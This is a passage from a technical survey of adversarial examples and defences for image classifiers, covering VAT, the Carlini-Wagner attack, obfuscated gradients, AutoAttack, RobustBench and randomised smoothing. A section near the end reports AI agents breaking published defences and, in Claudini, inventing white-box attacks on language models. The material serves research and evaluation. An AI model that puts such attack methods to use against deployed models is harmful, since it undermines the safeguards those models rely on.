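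With all 60,000 MNIST labels, VAT also did slightly better than adversarial training that used the labels. VAT had an error of 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for L2 adversarial training, 0.79% for the L∞ version and 1.11% for the plain network. The difference between VAT and L2 adversarial training is only seven digits in 10,000. The ladder network, a more elaborate design that learns to remove noise from its own layers, reached 0.57%.

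Miyato and colleagues got their best semi-supervised results by adding entropy minimisation, an older technique that penalises the entropy of each prediction, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. The two penalties complement each other because VAT alone does not penalise a uniform prediction. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a larger network had an error of 14.18% with VAT and 13.15% with both penalties. Shifting and flipping the training images lowered these figures to 11.36% and 10.55%. The best earlier result they listed was 11.29%, from a method that used much heavier distortions, including rotation and stretching.

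VAT was easy to tune. When ε is small, the penalty is about ½αε²λ₁, so changing α has the same effect as changing ε². Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 and adjusted only ε, but they needed labelled images to choose it. In the MNIST experiment with 100 training labels, they used another 1,000 labelled digits for this. The CIFAR-10 experiment was stricter, because they took the images for choosing ε from the 4,000 labelled ones.

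### VAT's standing in semi-supervised learning

Such choices make it hard to compare methods across papers. Oliver, Odena and colleagues therefore reimplemented the leading methods on one network, a Wide ResNet, in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018). They gave 1,000 tuning trials to each method and to a baseline that used only the labelled images. The table shows the test error.

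| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Pseudo-labelling treats the network's confident predictions as correct labels. The Π-model and Mean Teacher penalise changes in prediction under random distortions, and Mean Teacher takes its targets from a running average of the network's past weights. VAT was clearly the best single method on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN its lead over Mean Teacher was well within the variation between runs.

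The comparison also made unlabelled data look less valuable. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-model cut CIFAR-10 error from 34.85% to 12.36%. With a well-tuned baseline, it cut error only from 20.26% to 16.37%. A network trained first on labelled ImageNet photographs and then on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels reached 12.09%, lower than any of the semi-supervised methods. This requires a large labelled dataset of similar images, which many applications lack. Oliver and colleagues also found that semi-supervised methods can do much worse when the unlabelled images come from different classes than the labelled ones.

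Later methods mostly replaced small pixel perturbations with larger changes that keep the object recognisable. Suzuki and Sato kept VAT's search for the worst case but applied it to transformations, such as bending the image or shifting its colours. Power iteration still works, because the divergence has zero slope at the transformation that changes nothing. They report lower error than VAT on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using the test set-up of Oliver and colleagues.

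Unsupervised Data Augmentation (2019) and FixMatch (2020) replace the search for a worst-case perturbation with strong random distortions. They train the network to make the same prediction for a distorted unlabelled image as for the original or a mildly distorted copy. Both reached much lower error than VAT on CIFAR-10, so a worst-case direction is evidently not essential for learning from unlabelled images when good distortions are available. But choosing those distortions requires knowing which changes preserve the label, whereas VAT needs only a gradient with respect to the input.

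Researchers have also used VAT's search for other purposes. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, applied it to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, called the critic, scores them. In one popular version, the critic's scores for two images must not differ by more than the distance between the images. Earlier attempts to penalise violations directly had worked poorly beyond toy problems. Terjék argued that this was because randomly chosen pairs of images seldom come close to the worst violation. Power iteration finds a partner for each image that violates the limit much more, and with these pairs the direct penalty gave competitive results. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) describes versions of VAT for text and versions that perturb an image's compressed code in a generative model.

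### Is VAT a defence?

A network whose predictions barely change near each input should resist attack, and Miyato and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained one network with VAT and one without, made virtual adversarial examples from each, and tested both networks on both sets. The network trained with VAT made far fewer mistakes on both sets for ε between about 0.1, where the perturbations were almost invisible, and about 1, where the images were barely recognisable.

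The researchers trained and tested with VAT's own perturbations and did not try PGD, so the test has the same weakness as testing FGSM training with FGSM. The values of ε also can't be compared with the usual budgets. They are L2 distances, and the value that worked best in training on CIFAR-10 produced images that were almost totally corrupted.

VAT's perturbations are also weaker than a determined attacker's. The approximation ½rᵀHr gives the same value for r and −r, so the random starting vector determines which of the two VAT uses. In the logistic example, take p = 0.99 and a larger budget of ε = 0.5. A step along w towards the boundary lowers p to 0.89 and gives a true divergence of 0.081, while the opposite step raises p above 0.999 and gives a divergence of 0.016. VAT would take the harmless step about half the time, whereas an attack on the correct label would always move towards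 the boundary. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes VAT's perturbations as somewhere between random and adversarial.

Uesato and colleagues tested the effect of a stronger search by comparing two versions of VAT's loss, both adapted to L∞ perturbations. One replaced the power iteration with a single FGSM step, and the other used ten steps of PGD. They trained both versions on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Under a 20-step attack, the PGD version's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) and 1.6 points higher on SVHN (ε = 0.01). The one-step version still outperformed methods that used no unlabelled images, by about 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 points on SVHN. VAT's loss can therefore produce some robustness, but the comparison did not include the original L2 method with power iteration,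 so that method's resistance to PGD remains uncertain.

### Robust training with few labels

Uesato and colleagues had reason to expect unlabelled images to help, because most of the failures of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network occurred when a perturbation changed a correct prediction, and checking whether a prediction changes doesn't require a label. In the remaining failures, the network already misclassified the clean image.

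They tried two ways of using this. The first used the VAT loss with PGD. The second trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the others, and then ran adversarial training on all the images with those labels fixed. Combining the two worked best. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the combination reached 54.1% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 32.5% for training on the 4,000 labelled images alone and 55.5% for training with all 36,000 labels. With only 1,000 labels, it reached 47.7%.

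The labels didn't have to be very accurate. When Uesato and colleagues deliberately mislabelled half of the unlabelled images at random, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points. A network trained on a wrong label still learns to give the same answer throughout the region around an image.

Carmon and colleagues independently developed almost the same fixed-label method, which they called robust self-training. They kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The table compares it with a VAT-style method that found perturbations with PGD, and with TRADES, a supervised method whose loss resembles VAT's. The attack was tuned PGD with ε = 8/255.

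| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| VAT-style, with PGD | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

In the last row, ordinary self-training on the same data left the network completely vulnerable to attack, so extra images alone give no protection. The VAT-style method scored about one point higher than TRADES, which used a slightly larger network, and robust self-training scored seven points higher.

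Carmon and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap. The classifier that produced the fixed labels was 96% accurate on clean test images, so its labels were reliable. The VAT-style network had to rely on its own predictions as it trained, and robust training kept those less accurate. Entropy minimisation had helped VAT on clean images, but here, increasing its weight from 0 to 3 in a smaller network cut accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 15.4%, and clean accuracy fell to 19.1%. This may be because the penalty makes the network more confident in its predictions even when they are wrong.

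Carmon and colleagues measured how much labels matter on SVHN by removing them from the dataset's extra digits. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 4/255 was 75.3% without the extra digits, 86.0% with the digits but not their labels, and 86.4% with both, so the labels accounted for only 0.4 points of the 11.1-point improvement.

The same result holds in a mathematical model. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* studied two classes that form Gaussian clouds centred on opposite points, μ and −μ, in d dimensions. If n₀ labelled examples are enough for moderate clean accuracy, robust accuracy takes roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples need no labels. They train a classifier on the n₀ labelled examples and use it to label the rest. The final classifier is the average of these newly labelled examples, after flipping the sign of those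 labelled negative. As long as most labels are right, the wrong ones shorten the average but leave it pointing roughly towards μ, and the noise in individual examples cancels out.

The unlabelled images have to be relevant. When Carmon and colleagues replaced them with random pictures from Tiny Images, the gain in robustness almost disappeared, although an even mix of relevant and random images still helped noticeably. Uesato and colleagues used the same collection and found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 pictures lowered accuracy under the 20-step attack from 62.2% to 58.0%. They attributed the drop to the larger number of pictures that didn't belong to any CIFAR-10 class.

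The size of the improvement also depends on the attack. Under the 20-step attack, Uesato and colleagues' best network scored 63.7%, 6.5 points above TRADES. They then used a stronger attack, which aims at each wrong label in turn and takes 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. Against this attack, their network scored 56.3% and TRADES 52.6%, a lead of 3.7 points.

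## How can one tell whether a defence works?

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method does it efficiently. An attack such as PGD gives only an upper bound, because it can't try every perturbation. A proof gives a lower bound, because it may fail to cover some images that are in fact safe.

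For one MNIST network, trained to make such proofs easier, the lower and upper bounds on accuracy under attack almost meet. At ε = 0.3, a proof covers 93.32% of the test digits, and the attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) left 93.96% correctly classified. The remaining uncertainty concerns 64 of the 10,000 digits, which the attacks didn't change but the proof doesn't cover. Most defences come with an attack score and no proof, so a high score may only mean that the attack was weak.

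### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Defensive distillation was an early defence that looked very strong. A network's last step, the softmax function, turns its raw scores, called logits and written Z, into probabilities. Distillation first divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature:

probability of label i = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, also at T = 100, and uses it at T = 1. In the original tests, this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

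In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that many of these attacks had failed for a numerical reason. The second network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division by T. At T = 1, its top probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the others to zero, along with the gradient of the loss. Adversarial examples still existed, but the attacks had no gradient to follow to find them.

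The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this by working with the logits. To make the network choose a wrong label t, it looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( [highest logit among the labels other than t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

As long as another label has a higher logit than the target, f is positive, and reducing it narrows the gap. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, so the attack then only shrinks the perturbation. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit is clearly higher than the others, which produces more confident mistakes that also transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one.

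The constant c balances the two terms, and a binary search looks for the smallest value at which the attack still changes the label. The attack keeps each pixel between 0 and 1 by expressing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Apart from the new f and the change of variables, this is close to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues solved with L-BFGS.

The attack succeeded on every image tested against distilled networks, although distillation had seemed to stop 99.5% of attacks. Distillation made attacking only slightly harder. For randomly chosen target labels, the average L2 perturbation rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

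### Obfuscated gradients

Two years later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that the same kind of failure was common. It examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the defence's design spoils the gradient. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation limits the defenders had set.

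Some of these defences clean the image with an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence forwards as usual, but during backpropagation they treated the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps, because the cleaned image closely resembles the original. They called this method backward pass differentiable approximation. Xu and colleagues later treated a printer and camera in the same way.

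Other defences transform the image at random, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. Averaging gradients over many draws solves this, as it did for the 3D-printed turtle. A third group runs an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it, and gradients can vanish or explode as they pass back through the loop's many steps. Attackers avoided this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so they did not need to compute gradients through it.

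The six fully broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, leaving aside any adversarial training their makers had added. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%.

Mądry and colleagues' PGD training withstood the attacks, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It has no component that blocks the gradient, and gradient attacks fooled the network on many images, as they should if the gradient is informative. Mądry and colleagues also ran the usual checks for gradient masking. A network with informative gradients is easier to test reliably but is not necessarily robust. Na and colleagues' cascade training, the ninth defence, did not obfuscate its gradients either, but it kept only 15% accuracy at about half the perturbation budget.

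### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Almost no new defences came with a test against such an attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and bypassed all of them.

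The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Defenders had often reused an attack that had beaten an older defence, without adapting it to their own. Some had maximised a loss that did not reliably indicate whether an attack had succeeded, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed an adversarial example. Others had combined their defence with adversarial training that used a weak attack, and the result was less robust than adversarial training alone.

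One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions change abruptly and the gradient is useless. Its makers reported 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues later reduced this to 7.4% with a black-box attack restarted 30 times.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. They also acknowledged that some of the ideas might help in another form. But the result shows that a paper's use of an "adaptive attack" is little guarantee that its defence works. They concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

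### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein aimed to design a fixed test that would catch most weak evaluations without tuning. They traced many of PGD's failures to its step size and loss function.

With a fixed step size, PGD can jump back and forth across a maximum, as in the one-dimensional example where it alternated between two points. The loss then stops rising after a few steps, so a 1,000-step attack may be barely stronger than a much shorter one. Auto-PGD, a replacement for fixed-step PGD, starts with a step of 2ε to explore the allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

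The usual cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 10 and the other two have 8 and 4. The loss is 0.129. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the network's choice of label unchanged for every image, but the loss falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This is how distillation had hidden its gradient. Croce and Hein therefore divided one difference between logits by another:

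DLR = −(Z of the correct label − highest other Z) / (highest Z − third-highest Z)

In the example, this difference of logits ratio (DLR) is −2/6, or −0.33, at either scale. It becomes positive when the network misclassifies the input. The choice of loss can greatly change the accuracy measured under attack. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy had 79.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.2% with a version of the DLR loss that targets particular wrong labels.

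AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong labels.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores.

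The last two, FAB and Square Attack, help when the loss gradient is a poor guide for the first two. Against the k-winners-take-all defence, for example, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, although FAB fooled the network on no images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The table gives some of the results.

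| Defence | Images | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training (Carmon and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 18.5% |

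Adversarially trained networks typically lost a few points, while the scores of several other defences collapsed. The size of the drop also depended on how thoroughly the defenders had already tested their models. Uesato and colleagues had used a strong attack with many restarts, and their model's score barely changed. The one model whose score did not fall had been tested against PGD with 180 restarts.

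Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network more than any of the three gradient attacks did, which fits the earlier evidence that the network's thresholds flatten the gradient. AutoAttack still missed many adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, whose true robust accuracy is at most 7.4%. Croce and Hein therefore proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not the final one.

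### What RobustBench standardises

Even with a common attack, scores are hard to compare if researchers choose their own budgets and test images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses the same ones for every model in a given category. Croce and colleagues set ε at 8/255 for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the defenders' figures, and they mark models trained on extra data. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower score too.

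AutoAttack also warns of unreliable results. It flags a model for further testing if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking.

The leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier: those whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, those that make random choices, and those that run an optimisation loop on each input. These roughly match the three sources of obfuscated gradients, and no standard attack tests them reliably. The exclusions make the ranking more trustworthy, but they also keep out any good defences of these kinds. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable tests become available.

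Another drawback of testing at a single ε is that one network may be more robust than another at 8/255 but less robust at 12/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful perturbation for each image. One run then gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε. When they moved ε away from RobustBench's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

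They choose a combination of attacks to fit a given computing budget, measured in forward and backward passes through the network. On 13 defences not used to choose the combination, their L2 combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12, using 4,000 passes per image where AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Their L∞ combination did at least as well on 10 of 13, so AutoAttack remains the better test for some models. The combined attacks still give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every attack in the pool may miss the same adversarial example.

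### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Exact proofs become impractical for large networks. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), avoids analysing the network. It turns any classifier into a new, smoothed one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the original classifier on them all, and returns the most common label.

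Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the smoothed classifier's answer:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

A normal variable has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If 99% do, the radius is 1.16.

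The proof works because moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is short compared with σ. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with every other label on the far side. For that classifier, p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which reaches one half when ‖δ‖₂ = R. No network can do worse, so p stays above one half for every network when ‖δ‖₂ < R.

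The program has to estimate p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and used a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, that limit is 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises this maximum but makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p. Defenders therefore usually train the underlying network on noisy images.

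Certified accuracy is well below accuracy measured by attack. At an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues certified about 43% of test images, whereas one adversarially trained network from the same year classified 69.2% correctly under attack in Croce and Hein's tests. The networks differ, so the gap reflects both the certified network's weaker robustness and the proof's underestimate of it. Only the 43% is guaranteed to withstand future attacks within that radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

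The method works much less well for L∞ budgets. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 1.74. To certify that distance with σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to give about 99.975% of the noisy copies the same label, even though the noise has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white.

### Can AI agents test defences?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and many defences are never tested independently. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether AI agents could carry out these attacks. They found 211 distinct defence papers with public code but could get the code to run for only 46, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. Those 46 papers gave 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 defences that experts had rewritten as clean exercises for a self-study course.

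The agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on clean images. In the first version of the benchmark, the best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences into a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. One-step attacks worked on 13, and multi-step attacks broke 11. The agent never found the right fix for a defence with obfuscated gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, so some of the difficulty came from the software.

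A few months later, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model it names, broke 30% of the real defences. AI agents have become far more capable since, so they would probably score higher today.

Agents have also begun to invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new white-box attacks on language models, and the resulting attacks beat more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* argues that every defence should be tested against this kind of automated search. The result challenges the 2020 view that adaptive attacks can't be automated, although the evidence comes from language models and not from image classifiers.

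### What to expect of a new defence

Some checks take little computing and can expose a faulty test before anyone designs a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients, and the later studies add further requirements. A reader can reasonably expect the following:

- The paper states the norm, ε and pixel scale, and assumes that the attacker knows the defence as well as the network.
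- Iterative attacks do at least as much damage as one-step attacks, and white-box attacks at least as much as black-box or transferred ones.
- Random search finds no adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Accuracy keeps falling as ε grows, and an attack with no limit succeeds on every image.
- AutoAttack or something stronger sets the baseline, and an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack.
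- At least one attack targets the complete defence, with a loss that is high only when the attack is close to success. The paper explains which other attacks the researchers tried.
- If the defence is random, each attack step averages over many draws. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists too few draws among the recurring faults in published tests.
- If the defence includes adversarial training, the paper compares it with adversarial training alone.
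- A certificate comes with its norm, radius and confidence level, and applies to the classifier that people will actually use. With randomised smoothing, that means the vote and not the underlying network.
- The code and trained weights are public, so that other people can try to break the defence.

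## How far has robust accuracy risen, and what does it cost?

AutoAttack lets researchers compare networks from different years. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network classifies 44% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and by 2025 the best reported figure was 75%. The gains came from better training methods, larger networks and millions of computer-generated training images. Robust networks usually make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks do, and take several times as much computation to train.

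### Scores since 2018

The table shows some of the main advances on CIFAR-10. All rows except the last come from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench and give its lowest figure for each network. The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, in which Wu, Song and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own network in 2025. The numbers in a name like WideResNet-34-10 give the network's depth in layers and its width relative to a standard ResNet.

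| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
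| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |

On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, the RobustBench list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software starts with a ResNet-50 from 2019 at 29.2%. The best score rose to 38.1% in 2020, 47.6% in 2022 and 59.6% in 2023, and the top entry in a May 2026 copy has 59.7%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher result that is not on the list, 71.0% under AutoAttack, following RobustBench's procedure. The network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. It had a billion parameters and was trained on about a billion captioned images from the web.

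The ImageNet ranking also depends on ε: when Scionis and colleagues changed it, all ten of their models moved by at least two places.

### What produced the gains

Some RobustBench entries share a network or a dataset, so comparing them roughly separates the causes of the gains. With a WideResNet-34-10 and no added images, better training methods raised robust accuracy from 44.0% in 2018 to 58.0% in 2022.

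Larger networks also raised robust accuracy, though the gains eventually shrank. One 2021 project trained four networks with the same million generated images. Robust accuracy was 56.7% for a small ResNet-18, 60.7% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.2% for a WideResNet-70-16. Going from 70 to 106 layers added only 0.4 percentage points.

Extra training images gave another large gain. In 2020, adding photographs to the training set raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.1% to 65.9%. Researchers then replaced the photographs with images from diffusion models, which create a picture by removing random noise in stages. The quality of the generator seems to matter as well as the number of images. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% with 100 million generated images in 2021, and 67.3% with only 20 million from a better generator in 2023.

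On ImageNet, newer architectures account for much of the rise. A ResNet-50 reached 35.0% robust accuracy in 2020, while a ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network of about the same size, reached 49.5% in 2023. Small design choices can also matter a lot. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) gained robustness by using several convolutional layers to first process the image, instead of a single step that cuts it into patches.

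### Why robust training needs more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues explained the need for data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, using the two Gaussian clouds that Carmon and colleagues later adopted. Suppose each input has 10,000 features, each equal to +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5.

A learner with one labelled example can use the example's features as the weights of a linear classifier, flipping their signs if the label is negative. On new inputs, the score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.1. An L∞ attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the score by about 0.5 × 4.1 for each of the 10,000 features, or about 20,000 in total, so the classifier gets almost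 every input wrong.

Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise in each weight to a tenth and brings the average absolute weight down to about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, and almost every input is still classified correctly. As with FGSM on a linear classifier, small effects that mostly cancel on clean inputs add up under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, every learning method needs extra data to achieve robust accuracy, and that this extra amount grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. Photographs don't follow this distribution, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 requires.

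The effects of too little data also appear during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through PGD training and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak made plain PGD training about as good as TRADES, with robust accuracy on RobustBench of 53.4% for PGD and 53.1% for TRADES, although the PGD network was twice as wide. Some apparent improvements in training methods may therefore have come from stopping at a better time.

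Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data while keeping the length of training the same. Their transformer's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with only real CIFAR-10 images, 62.6% when a tenth of the images were generated, and 73.8% when nine tenths were. Accuracy was 73.6% with generated images alone, so the real images added almost nothing once the generator had been trained on them.

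### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. Seven versions of the image generators supplied pictures of different quality. The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

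L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that remains at any scale. B and E depend on the FID, and E is higher for lower-quality images. The fitted formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators left out of the fit.

With good generated images, extra computation helped most when network size (N) and training set size (D) grew at about the same rate. By this rule, the previous record network, with 267 million parameters and 70.7% robust accuracy, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.6%. The researchers then used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations on the network that reached 73.7%.

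The formula predicts a ceiling near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any network they trained, and they fitted the formula only to WideResNets trained with one method. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that scaling that method will be enough, but a better architecture or training method could scale differently.

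### How people did on the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% could come from a fault in the formula or from attacked images that no longer show the object named by their label. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 model classified the attacked versions, and the three people also classified the clean originals.

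The people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44% of them right. If people would also have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, because fewer than two of the four participants chose the original label and none chose it with high confidence. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently turned one recognisable object into another. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

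The match between the two 90% figures could be partly a coincidence. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the result doesn't show how people would do against an attack designed to fool them. People also misclassified some of these images before the attack, which accounts for roughly a third of the errors behind the 90.5% figure. The three participants, all members of the research team, are too few to establish a human limit. Still, the test is good evidence that some attacks at ε = 8/255 change what people see, and in those cases a network's answer shouldn't be counted as wrong just because it differs from the original label.

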